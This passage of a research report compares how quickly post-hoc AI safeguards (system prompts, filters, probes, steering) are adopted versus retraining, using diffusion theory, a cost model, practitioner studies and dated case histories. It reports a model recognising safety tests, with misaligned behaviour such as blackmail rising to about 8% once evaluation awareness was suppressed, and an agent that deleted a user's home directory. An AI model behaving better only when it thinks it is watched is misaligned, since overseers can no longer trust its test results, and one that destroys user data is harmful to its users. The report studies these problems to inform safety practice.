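| Relative advantage: it seems better than what exists now | High for small faults | High for clearly defined harms | Low, since it can make answers less coherent | High for faults that appear in many settings |
| Compatibility: it fits the adopter's needs, values and experience | High | High, since it resembles a spam filter | Low, since it needs special software to run the model | High in a laboratory, low in most other companies |
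| Simplicity: it is easy to understand and use | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Trialability: adopters can experiment with it first | High | High, through shadow deployment | High for those with the weights | Low |
| Observability: others can see its results | Medium, since the text is readable but its effects are spread out | High, since staff can count blocked requests | Low | Low, since many changes arrive together |

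On these scores, prompts should spread fastest, followed by filters. Retraining and steering should be slower, and steering may well spread slowest outside the laboratories. The theory therefore doesn't predict that training-free methods as a group will spread faster, since steering scores badly even though it often requires no training, and a dedicated filter scores well despite requiring it.

Legal Evolution, a website about innovation in the legal industry, cites Rogers's estimate that the five attributes explain 49% to 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread. That range doesn't apply directly to the table, because Rogers was concerned with how potential adopters themselves see an innovation. Ratings can also be circular if researchers collect them after an innovation has succeeded. *Dealing with the complex dynamics of teaching hospitals* cites evidence that relative advantage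 does not guarantee adoption.

According to *Fitting Health Financing Reforms to Context*, a study of why a funding reform spread slowly in Uganda, the theory predicts that a greater perceived advantage speeds adoption regardless of objective measurements. A team that sees a new prompt fix three bad answers may therefore conclude that it works and release it, although the prompt may fail on the next thirty. Easy trials make this more likely. *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, a study of solar panels in Finland, explains that small trials reduce uncertainty by showing adopters whether something works under their own conditions. A small trial may show whether a safeguard works for ordinary users, but it provides little evidence about rare harms or skilled attackers.

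Rogers also observed that preventive innovations tend to spread slowly because their benefit is that something doesn't happen. This could slow the adoption of safety filters, since staff can see each customer a filter wrongly blocks but rarely learn what would have happened if it had let a harmful answer through. Adoption may therefore be slow until a public incident speeds it up.

*A diffusion of innovations measurement scale* adds a sixth attribute, reinvention, which is how far adopters can modify an innovation. Prompts score highest on it because anyone can reword them. Rewording also weakens the evidence for a prompt, since test results for one version may not apply to another.

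### A break-even example

As a hypothetical example, suppose that retraining and re-testing a model to fix one fault costs $200,000, and that a filter that catches the same fault costs $0.0002 per request. The filter is cheaper until it has handled one billion requests ($200,000 ÷ $0.0002). A company with a million requests a day would take 1,000 days to reach that number, perhaps longer than it keeps the model, while one with ten million a day would take 100 days.

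The break-even point moves when the example includes other costs. One of these is delay. If the fault does $5,000 of damage a day, and the filter is ready in 3 days while retraining takes 60, waiting for retraining adds 57 × $5,000, or $285,000. In general:

break-even requests = (R + h × d) ÷ c

R is the cost of retraining, h is the harm per day, d is the number of extra days retraining takes, and c is the filter's cost per request. Each row of the table changes one assumption.

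| Assumption | Break-even point | Time to reach it at 10 million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 1 billion requests | 100 days |
| $80,000 of the $200,000 is for testing, and the filter needs the same tests | 600 million | 60 days |
| The filter wrongly blocks one request in 1,000, at a cost of $0.05 each | 800 million | 80 days |
| The fault does $5,000 of damage a day, and retraining takes 57 days longer | 2.4 billion | About 243 days |

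Testing has a large effect on cost. A company that re-tests its model after retraining but releases prompts and filters untested will find the post-hoc methods cheaper partly because it has skipped their validation. If low cost drives fast adoption, weak validation may contribute by keeping the cost low.

The company can combine the two methods. At ten million requests a day, a filter costs $2,000 a day, so using it alone from day 3 would cost about $724,000 in the first year. Retraining alone would cost $485,000, including the damage done while users wait. Running the filter only until the retrained model is ready would cost $114,000 for the filter and $200,000 for retraining, or $314,000 in total. At a million requests a day, the filter alone would be the cheapest option, at about $72,000 for the year.

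So even a company that would do better to retrain in the long run has a reason to add a filter first. In a count of which method companies adopted first, both companies would be listed under the filter, although the larger one planned to remove it within two months.

The example rests on two assumptions that are rarely true: that the filter and retraining are equally effective, and that retraining is a separate project. A laboratory about to train a new model can add examples of the fault to that run for much less than $200,000. A customer fine-tuning someone else's model might have to pay again each time the supplier retires the base model.

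### Costs that arrive later

The main reasons to retrain appear after the quick fix is in place. Filter costs grow with traffic, as in the example, and so do delays. A person asking a single question would hardly notice a filter that adds a tenth of a second to each call. But an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, might call the main model 200 times, so the same filter would add 20 seconds to the task.

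Wrongful blocks add up too. Suppose a company installs three filters for different harms, and each wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. If their mistakes are independent, together they block about 1.5%. The team behind each filter may consider its error rate acceptable, while nobody is responsible for the total.

Additions can also affect each other in ways that are hard to predict. Developers sometimes prompt a model to explain its reasoning in the answer. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that this instruction can trigger a filter meant to stop people from extracting the model's internal reasoning. The system may then refuse the request or pass it to an older model, so a customer who moves a working prompt to Fable 5 could get answers from Opus 4.8.

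Anthropic's own tests show that the same kind of addition can help one model and perhaps harm another. The company tested long conversations about child safety through its API with no system prompt and in claude.ai. Fable 5 responded appropriately in 88% of conversations through the API and 96% in claude.ai, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 92% to 85%. The error margins on the Sonnet figures were 3 and 4 percentage points, so the drop could be partly chance, but Sonnet showed no sign of Fable 5's improvement.

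On single harmful requests, Fable 5 gave harmful responses 3.1% of the time without a system prompt and 1.5% of the time in claude.ai. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.01% to 0.49%. That may be a good trade-off for a consumer product, but it only benefits people who use that product. A business that uses Fable 5 through the API, without Anthropic's consumer prompt, gets the model's original behaviour, whereas retraining would have changed the behaviour for both groups.

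The protection that retraining gives is also limited, because it lasts only as long as the model does. A laboratory has to repeat the relevant training for the next model, though it can reuse the data. The limit is stricter for customers. OpenAI will shut down the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 in January 2027, along with every fine-tuned model based on it, so even a customer who fine-tuned it on the first day would get only 21 months of use.

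### Correction cascades

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015), a paper by Google engineers, describes another drawback of quick fixes. It borrows the idea of technical debt from software engineering, where it means the future work a team creates by taking a shortcut now. One form of this debt is the correction cascade. A team that has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one builds a second model, which takes the first one's output and learns a small correction. Other teams may then build corrections on top of that.

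Suppose a model predicts that heavy parcels will arrive in 8 days when they really take 10, so another team adds a correction of 2 days. Later the model's own team teaches it to allow for weight, and it predicts 9.5 days. The model has improved, but the corrected forecast, which used to be exactly right, is now 11.5 days, a day and a half too long. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock, in which improving any one part makes the whole system worse, so each part becomes hard to change. They recommend either giving the original model the information it needs to learn the correction itself or accepting the extra work of a separate model, both of which require more training.

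Prompts for language models show a similar pattern. Developers used to write emphatic instructions because models often failed to use tools, such as web search, when they should. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 follow the system prompt more closely, so the same instructions may now make them use tools too often. It advises developers to tone the wording down. OpenAI's *Prompt Migration Guide*, written for GPT-4.1, describes a "consistent need" to adapt prompts tailored to the limitations of earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* adds that old prompts often specify too much and can make answers mechanical. For the company's newest model family, *Using GPT-6* strongly recommends that developers check their instruction files, because unclear or conflicting guidance can cause the model to stop work early.

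Anthropic's advice on reusing prompts across models has changed. Its 2025 guide listed easy model updates as a reason to prefer prompts over fine-tuning, because "Prompts usually work across versions without changes". By September 2026, its *Prompt engineering overview* no longer included that list, and the company now has nine separate prompting guides for different models. It also publishes a safety instruction about children's medicine doses in four wordings for different models, and developers should copy the wording exactly. A company that adopted one of these wordings would have to replace or at least retest it when changing models.

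The comparison with correction cascades has limits. A person can read and rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, while the corrections in Sculley and colleagues' paper were trained models. Customers' old prompts have not stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from releasing better models either, and customers adjust to the new models at their own expense. This is closer to the 2015 paper's problem of undeclared consumers, in which other systems come to depend on a model's output without its owners knowing. OpenAI reduces the problem by giving at least six months' notice before it retires most generally available models. Customers can use this time to compare the old and new models on the same requests, though someone has to pay for this validation.

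How much the problem applies to a filter depends on what the filter reads. A filter that reads only text and blocks harmful answers doesn't over-correct when the main model improves, because it just blocks fewer answers. Aligner, which rewrites the main model's answers, is much closer to the original idea of a cascade. Probes and steering vectors depend on one model's activations, so a new model needs new ones. When Anthropic ran a public contest to break safeguards like Fable 5's on Opus 4.8, it had to train a separate probe for that model from the same data. Sculley and colleagues warn that a threshold set by hand may no longer be valid after a model update, and this would also apply to the score at which a probe flags a conversation.

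Old additions can be dangerous if nobody removes them. The 2015 paper cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. In the break-even example, the larger company saves money only if someone checks that the retrained model no longer needs the filter and then switches it off.

Retraining a model to fix one fault can also alter unrelated behaviour, because Sculley and colleagues' principle that "Changing Anything Changes Everything" applies to training data and settings. This is a large part of why a retrained model needs so much testing. A filter leaves the main model's answers to other questions unchanged unless it blocks them by mistake.

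The guides from OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence that old prompts can cause trouble with new models, but neither company reports how often this happens or how much it costs. The guides also don't show whether a quick fix makes a laboratory less likely to repair the model itself. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 still gave specific guidance on using illegal drugs, a behaviour Anthropic had already noted in Opus 4.8. Anthropic added an instruction to Fable 5's default prompt to refuse details such as doses and drug combinations, and said that training the model to make this distinction was a priority for future releases. If later models still give such guidance when tested without the prompt, that would suggest Anthropic has used the prompt instead of repairing the model.

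## What practitioners report in surveys and interviews

Most studies of companies that build on language models cover general product engineering, such as making an assistant accurate and fast enough. Fewer cover alignment, such as preventing harmful answers or resisting misuse. A team's reasons for using prompts to make a sales assistant accurate may not apply to safeguards.

### Why teams prompt instead of tuning

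The most detailed evidence on the choice between prompting and retraining concerns agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users. They started with their own contacts at large technology companies, then looked in other industries and regions. They also advertised an online survey of 47 optional questions at events for agent builders, in an online course and on social media. Of the 306 respondents, 86 had an agent in production or in a pilot. The work ran from April to November 2025.

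Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams (70%) used off-the-shelf models without fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. With so few teams, the true share could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, even if the sample were random. The sample was not random, and the researchers present their results as qualitative evidence rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Two of the teams said that existing models already met their needs. Teams also said that tuning takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. They preferred methods they could control, understand and revise quickly. These reasons fit the explanations based on low fixed cost and reversibility.

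Model changes can break prompts too, which weakens the argument about such changes, although prompts are easier to repair. One team kept its old model running alongside the new one because its prompts, tests and surrounding software depended so closely on the old model's behaviour.

Maintaining prompts also takes work. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) draws on interviews with 16 developers, whom the researchers recruited mainly through their own networks. The interviews yielded 141 statements about questions developers ask when they change a prompt. In the survey by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 79% of the 53 people who answered a question about prompts wrote them by hand, often with help from a language model. Only 9% used software that optimises prompts automatically.

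Six of the 20 interviewed teams used tuned models. Two fine-tuned routinely, three did so only for certain business clients, and one used a model trained with reinforcement learning for scientific discovery. Speed may have been one reason, since three of the four teams with strict limits on response time fine-tuned. Another team fine-tuned an open-source model for a high-traffic task because a closed model would have cost too much. These few cases fit the prediction that companies with heavy traffic tend to retrain.

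These reasons all concern accuracy, speed and cost, so they show little about how the teams would choose between a safety filter and safety training. The 70% figure measures how common prompting was among these teams in 2025, not how fast it spread.

### How teams test their products

In the same survey, 31 people answered a question about how their teams check their agents. Of these, 74% used human reviewers, 52% had a language model judge the output and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% doesn't measure how heavily they relied on human reviewers, although the paper's abstract describes them as depending primarily on human evaluation.

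Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known right answers). Instead, they compared versions on live users, collected feedback or monitored the system in use. Good tests were often hard to build. For example, one team's agent helped clinicians get insurance approval for treatments, and its mistakes might become visible only later, as financial losses or delays for patients. Teams that used a model as a judge always combined it with human review. In some teams, experts checked the answers the judge was unsure about and a random sample of the others.

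*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Seventeen of them (63%) had little confidence that model updates improved their products. Seven (26%) had no explicit criteria for evaluation, and 19 (70%) left testing to developers as a side task. These percentages are imprecise because the sample is so small that a single company changes each one by almost four points. Lu and colleagues also use these results to argue for their own benchmark.

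The benchmark does show why a customer may not be able to rely on a supplier's test scores. Lu and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, in two coding products, and it scored 64.41 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. Because the surrounding software made so much difference, a company has to test its own product to learn whether a new model improves it. A company that can't do this for a new model probably can't do it for a new prompt or filter either.

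In *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what testing involves. In early 2025 they interviewed 19 people recruited through professional networks, social media and industry conferences. The interviewees' products included a system that summarises doctor-patient conversations, voice assistants for cars and a chatbot for training support. Twelve of the 19 began with "vibe checks", informal trials to see whether the answers seem right. Seventeen collected user feedback, 15 worked with subject experts and 13 tried automated tests, though some found standard benchmarks almost useless for their products.

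Informal checks can be fairly systematic. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, checked whether the results sounded like a real person, and kept marks in a large spreadsheet. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that teams need such judgement because the systems' outputs vary and often have no single right answer, and that researchers should help teams organise it rather than try to replace it.

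This argument is good for qualities such as tone but weak for rare harms. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 requests, someone who reads 100 randomly chosen answers has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous ones.

The reliance on human judgement is older than prompting and should not be blamed on it. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues from before the boom in language models, in which 71% of participants trusted manual inspection over automated measures. They also cite research at Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Even with Microsoft's resources, teams there spent 76.6% of their evaluation effort on manual testing, and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

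### Why test results often lead to no change

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, 17 of whom had trouble turning test results into improvements. The researchers call this the results-actionability gap.

Feedback can be hard to act on, partly because it often describes an overall impression. One team tested its chatbot with a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team accepted the criticism but did not know whether to change the prompt's tone, the chatbot's persona, the length of its answers or the order of the conversation.

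The other cause is that practitioners may not be able to tell from a precise score which part of the system is at fault. A wrong answer might come from the prompt, the main model, the temperature setting, the document retrieval software, or several of these together. One participant asked, "Which dials do I change?" Another said that the fault might lie in a combination of six components, and that finding it would require a separate set of tests.

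Organisational problems widen the gap. One participant's team measured groundedness, the degree to which the source documents support an answer. When she asked whether a bad score would lead the company to withdraw the product, nobody answered. Another participant said that when teams find problems late in development, they release the product anyway and plan to deal with the problems afterwards.

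A score is useful as validation only if someone has decided what result would stop a release. Without that threshold, a company can spend a lot on testing and still release a safeguard that doesn't work. When nobody knows which part of a system caused a fault, teams may also favour a quick fix, such as editing the prompt. But van der Maden and colleagues did not compare how often teams changed each part.

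They advise teams to write down, before building each component, what is likely to go wrong, how they would notice and what they could adjust. They also suggest changing one thing at a time and recording the effect, which is slower than rewriting everything at once but gives the team evidence about which change worked. Their sample may make practice look better than it is, because people who already care about evaluation were probably more likely to agree to an interview.

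### What teams do about harm and misuse

Evidence on safeguards is thinner. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed developers who build software on other people's models. They recruited most of the developers through Hugging Face, a site for sharing model weights, and analysed 16 interviews. Seven of the 16 filtered inputs or outputs. One used Llama Guard, a ready-made guard model, and another used text-matching rules to remove private information.

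Eleven of the 16 repeatedly improved their models or systems. This category includes rewriting prompts, switching models and retraining on better data, so the count doesn't show which was most common. One developer changed a prompt to make a model more polite. Another retrained a speech recognition system on more varied accents so that it would work for children in rural areas, which a prompt or filter probably couldn't have achieved.

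Gao and colleagues also surveyed 86 people with experience building AI software, recruited through the research-participant platform Prolific. Their questions on practices covered only those practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. Slightly fewer than half had mentioned filters, so the survey doesn't estimate how common filters are.

Survey respondents tested the model's own behaviour more regularly than they tested against misuse, averaging 3.22 and 2.94 respectively on a four-point scale. About 27% gave misuse testing a low priority. Yet when the researchers classified 874 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, 27.7% involved malicious use. The database depends on what people submit, so it can't show how often misuse happens, but it suggests that misuse testing shouldn't be neglected. Some interviewees' safety tests were also very basic.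 One team picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe.

Agent builders tend to limit the damage a model can do instead of changing its behaviour. The teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed put correctness ahead of security, and relied on security measures such as giving agents read-only access to data. In the survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. Restricting permissions needs no training and works whatever the model answers, but it doesn't prevent answers that are harmful in themselves.

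Rules can also be quick to write but wrong for the product. A participant in the study by van der Maden and colleagues described how hard it is to use a list of forbidden words for a music catalogue. Song lyrics contain every word such a list might block, and some artists' names would trigger it too.

Two further interview studies suggest why known risks stay unaddressed. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) draws on interviews with 35 IBM developers who build agents on different product teams. They were more likely to act on a risk that threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users, safety in production or a client's needs. They hesitated to take measures that made the product less valuable, delayed it or seemed to be someone else's responsibility. Because all 35 worked at IBM, the pattern may partly reflect that company's culture and structure.

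One participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of agents for software engineering, said, "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". Another described thousands of sub-agents that lost their instructions when they ran out of room for them, then deleted a user's home directory. The paper concludes that prompts can guide an agent but can't reliably enforce a rule, and recommends building the most important limits into the underlying software.

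These accounts suggest that the pressure for speed works against safeguards as well as retraining. A filter that delays a launch or blocks useful answers meets some of the same resistance as a training run. If companies do adopt post-hoc safeguards quickly, they probably adopt them fastest when the safeguards cause little delay and block few useful answers.

### Responsible AI work since 2019

Fairness research found similar problems before language models became common products. In an influential early study, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein and colleagues asked what practitioners needed. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, place it among early studies in which many practitioners had never tested for fairness, and some looked for bias only after outsiders had reported it. Existing guidance was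 too general to help with everyday decisions, and the researchers called for advice on the practical work of collecting data, building models and releasing systems.

Deng and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the 2019 paper, reviewed 161 studies of industry practice from 2019 to August 2025. They found real progress, especially from 2023 onwards. More companies had specialist staff, regular fairness tests and written procedures. But more than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work less priority than other AI development, and staff often had to fit it into schedules and budgets that product teams had set.

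Fairness toolkits show that free, easy additions don't always spread fast. Companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google released free software for measuring bias, which developers could try without changing a model. Yet studies before 2022 consistently found that few practitioners knew these tools well, and reports of regular use became common only from 2023. Using the tools also didn't guarantee valid tests. Many users didn't understand how the measures differed, and some ran every available measure and picked results that made a model look fair.

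Most of the 161 studies concern models that predict things such as who is likely to repay a loan. They are good evidence of how companies treat work that competes with a launch, but weaker evidence of how they treat safeguards for language models. Nearly all the studies rely on what people said in interviews, surveys or workshops, and only two included controlled experiments.

### Testing the access and organisation explanations

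Van der Maden and colleagues directly support the access explanation. They observe that customers who use a model through an interface can't retrain it and have to rely on methods such as system prompts. But they deliberately recruited people who work this way, so their interviews can't show what those people would have done with more access.

In the agent study, 17 of the 20 teams used closed models and three used open-source ones. Six teams used tuned models, so at least three of those six also used closed models. They may have used a supplier's fine-tuning service or tuned a second model to work alongside the closed one. Closed models therefore did not rule out tuning, and teams that avoided it mainly cited effort and upkeep. These interviews took place before OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service in May 2026, so access may matter more now.

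A fair comparison would also need to include companies that have access to model weights. Gao and colleagues came closest by recruiting through Hugging Face, but their broad category of repeated improvements doesn't show how many developers retrained their models. Lack of access to weights plausibly explains why customers of closed models prefer prompts, but none of these studies measured how much of that preference would remain if they had access.

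Product teams do seem able to change prompts themselves, which fits the organisation explanation. Fifteen of the 16 developers interviewed for *Understanding Developer Information Needs* had developed their prompts inside a code repository, the shared store where programmers keep and revise software, so they could presumably change a prompt much as they would any other part of the program. In the IBM interviews, developers hesitated over risks they considered outside their job, which could lead a product team to patch a fault without asking another team to retrain the model. None of these studies compared companies that separate product work from training with companies that combine them, so the explanation's main prediction remains untested.

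The laboratories that train the leading models have every method available, but the studies cover them the least. Deng and colleagues write that researchers still need to study how responsible AI work happens at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

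## Case histories of methods moving from paper to product

Public records show at least roughly when a handful of methods were first published and first used in a product. Most of these cases come from companies that build their own models and could have retrained them instead, so lack of access to the models can't explain why they chose these methods.

### LinkedIn's re-ranking of job candidates

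LinkedIn Recruiter, a search product for employers, is an early, well-documented case that predates chatbots. A trained model scores candidates by how likely a successful hire is. Ranking by score alone could leave women or men under-represented compared with everyone who met the search criteria. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn corrected this by reordering the results after scoring. The re-ranker needed no training and left the scoring model unchanged.

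LinkedIn sets each gender's target share equal to its share of everyone who meets the search criteria. The software then fills the list one place at a time. If a gender would otherwise fall below its target number (rounded down), the software picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that gender. If no gender would, it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender still below its target number (rounded up).

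Suppose 60% of qualified candidates are women. The top three men score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the top three women score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Ranking by score would put all three men first. With re-ranking, a man still takes first place, because neither minimum applies yet. At second place, the minimum for women is 60% of 2, which is 1.2 and rounds down to 1, so a woman takes it. A man takes third place and women take the next two, so the top five has two men and three women.

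LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half saw re-ranked results and the rest saw the original order. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. Among the top 100 candidates, the more under-represented gender averaged about 77% of its target share without re-ranking and 99% with it. Recruiters sent about as many messages as before, and candidates accepted about as many. LinkedIn then extended re-ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide.

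Few of the teams in the interview studies described a test as good as this one, which used a control group and real users before the full launch. But the gain in representation was almost guaranteed, because the software enforces the same quantity that the test measured. The check for side effects was more informative, but it counted messages rather than hires, and the published totals don't separate women from men.

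Geyik and colleagues give three practical reasons for correcting the results instead of the model:

- The same re-ranker works with any scoring model, so it can serve several products and remain in place when a model changes.
- LinkedIn applies business rules after scoring, such as removing candidates who already work for the recruiter's company. A correction made earlier could be undone by these rules, so it works better as the last step.
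- Engineers can build the re-ranker as a separate service without changing much of the existing system.

They add that removing bias from the training data is hard because other details about a candidate can reveal the same protected attribute. They still see better training as a useful complement to re-ranking, which serves as a "fail-safe".

These reasons are more about how easily the method fits into an existing system than about the price of a training run. They only partly support the organisational explanation, that a product team can act by itself. The re-ranker was technically separate, but Geyik and colleagues found that adoption first required agreement among the product, legal, public relations, engineering and AI teams.

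LinkedIn also chose the simplest of the four algorithms in the paper. It was easy to implement, and testing several at once would have made it harder to get statistically clear results. The algorithm is guaranteed to meet every minimum only for attributes with up to three values. A company that wanted to apply it to combinations of gender and age group would need a different algorithm or new tests.

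Two of the paper's authors described the work in a LinkedIn engineering post in October 2018. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) lists the post in its bibliography. The paper followed in May 2019, at least four months after the test. It is unclear whether the test came before or after the post.

### Filters, probes and tools that read activations

Anthropic published its paper on Constitutional Classifiers, the filters described earlier, on January 31, 2025. In February it opened a public demonstration and invited people to try to break the system. The first documented adoption in a product came on May 22, 2025, 111 days after the paper, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these filters.

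A safety rule largely determined that date. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and its policy required stronger safeguards in that case. This fits the prediction that post-hoc fixes cluster around launches, but later training has not replaced these filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding ways past a safeguard, on the company's biological weapons classifiers from April 20 to September 11, 2026. Anthropic had revised its classifiers by then, but it was still using this type of safeguard almost 16 months after Opus 4 launched.

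In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues write that their findings had already informed Google's deployment of probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. The probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks.

The starting date is harder to choose. Kramár and colleagues credit linear probes to Alain and Bengio, who introduced them in 2016 to study what the layers of a neural network represent. The Kramár paper also builds on probe designs that other researchers published in 2025. The time to product use is about nine years from 2016 and at most about a year from the 2025 designs. Google's own paper came out at the same time as the product use or later.

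Much of the work was turning a known technique into a usable product. Probes that Google trained on short prompts performed badly on long ones, and training them on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so the team designed probes that could learn from short prompts and still handle long ones. Counting the days from paper to product makes this engineering look like delay, although it was part of making the method work.

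Kramár and colleagues chose probes partly because checking every exchange with a second, equally capable language model could double the cost. They also argue that current training can't make a model refuse harmful requests reliably enough. Google therefore uses probes in addition to safety training, much as LinkedIn treated re-ranking as a complement to better training data. Such cases can't be classified as a company adopting one method instead of another.

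*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that translates activations into ordinary language. One added model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction accurate. Nothing in this training directly requires the descriptions to be true or readable, so the researchers check important findings with other methods.

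Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into text to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026, and published the paper on the method on May 7. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic runs monitors in production that are based on tools of this kind. If these monitors use the published method, it went from paper to documented product use in at most seven months. The method is post-hoc but far from training-free. It adds two models that start as copies of the main model, so building the tool could easily take more compute than a small fine-tuning job.

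### Steering has reached testing, but perhaps not products

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* appeared in August 2023. Nine months later, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a public research demo that was available for only a day. Anthropic had steered this version of Claude 3 Sonnet so strongly towards the Golden Gate Bridge that it kept bringing the bridge up. In December 2024 Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, opened a service called Ember that let developers steer open-weight Llama models. The launch doesn't show that any customer's live product relied on steering.

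The clearest practical use came in September 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Such tests put a model in invented situations where it could misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone. They lose their value if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* includes experiments in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated.

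Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but rose to roughly 8% when the researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and more elaborate methods did no better. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports the effect more cautiously: the model mentioned being tested much less often, and misaligned behaviour increased in some cases.

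The 8% figure does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves with real users. The vector may have contained other concepts related to misalignment, so steering may have caused some of the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but considers it important to check. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a critique of the DeepMind essay, argues that 8% is more believable than 0%, and that the essay never explains how researchers would notice that a test had stopped measuring what they care about.

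In this episode, a simple, training-free method exposed a flaw in validation, whereas the usual worry is that validation lags behind such methods. The earlier test results had become misleading because the trained model could recognise the tests.

Steering also suits testing better than it suits a live product. Researchers have access to the activations, need the effect only for the length of an experiment, and can accept some loss of coherence that would annoy customers. In principle, Anthropic could steer a live model in the opposite direction, so that it always behaved as if it were being tested. But a model that assumed every situation was a test might treat a real emergency as fiction, and Anthropic would need to measure such side effects before steering a live model this way.

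### Where reweighting appears in products

Token-level reweighting for safety is older than steering. By September 2020, researchers at the software company Salesforce had published GeDi, which uses a small guiding model to make toxic words less likely as a larger model writes. It is unclear whether any company relies on such reweighting for safety in a live product. The lack of a well-known case is only weak evidence that none does, since a provider controls how tokens are sampled and could reweight them without telling customers.

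Two related uses are better documented. Google's SynthID Text watermarks Gemini's answers with a secret scoring rule that helps choose among candidate tokens, leaving a statistical pattern that software can detect. Google DeepMind researchers described it in *Nature* in October 2024, after a live experiment on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. OpenAI's Structured Outputs, released in August 2024, blocks any token that would break the format a developer specified.

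Watermarking and format checking show that large providers can intervene at every token in a live product, though neither is a safety filter. The harder part of building a safety filter is probably the scoring, because it requires predicting where an unfinished answer is heading, whereas software can calculate a watermark score or check a format exactly and with little compute.

Best-of-N has reached users less directly. In its 2023 paper on Llama 2, Meta describes using it to select answers during training and then fine-tuning the model on them. Meta generated the extra answers during training rather than for every user request, which fits the break-even argument for products with heavy traffic. This also makes adoptions harder to count, because a selection method from research on post-hoc alignment became one step in retraining.

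### Four retraining methods for comparison

Constitutional AI trains a model using written principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers, learns from the revisions, and is then trained by reinforcement learning, with an AI system judging answers against the principles. Anthropic published the method on December 15, 2022 and launched Claude 89 days later, on March 14, 2023. A few partners had tested Claude privately before the launch, so the first practical use may have come sooner. In May, Anthropic published the constitution it had used.

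OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI published the paper on December 20, 2024, 15 days after it released the full version of o1, one of the models it had trained this way. OpenAI's safe-completions method rewards a model for giving the most helpful answer that remains safe, instead of training it to choose only between full compliance and refusal. OpenAI published that work on August 7, 2025, the same day it launched GPT-5, which it had trained with the method.

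In all three cases the method's developer was also its first adopter. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), by contrast, was developed by one organisation and adopted by another. Researchers at Stanford published it in May 2023 as a simpler way to train on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. About six months later, in December, the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, which it had trained with DPO, and began serving it through its API.

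### The dates side by side

The table gives the dates for all the methods. Where the start or end date is uncertain, it gives a limit instead of a single figure.

| Method | First public description | First documented product use | Interval | What someone trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Post-hoc** | | | | |
| LinkedIn's re-ranking | October 2018 (post), May 2019 (paper) | 2018, LinkedIn Recruiter | Unclear from the post, negative from the paper | Nothing beyond the existing scoring model |
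| Constitutional Classifiers | January 31, 2025 | May 22, 2025, Claude Opus 4 | 111 days | The filters |
| Probes for misuse | 2016 (linear probes), 2025 (closest designs) | By January 2026, Gemini | About nine years, or about one year at most | The probes |
| Tools that turn activations into text | May 7, 2026 | By December 3, 2026, Anthropic's monitors | At most seven months, if the monitors use the published method | Two models that start as copies of the main one |
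| Steering | August 2023 | None clearly documented | More than three years so far | Nothing, for a simple vector |
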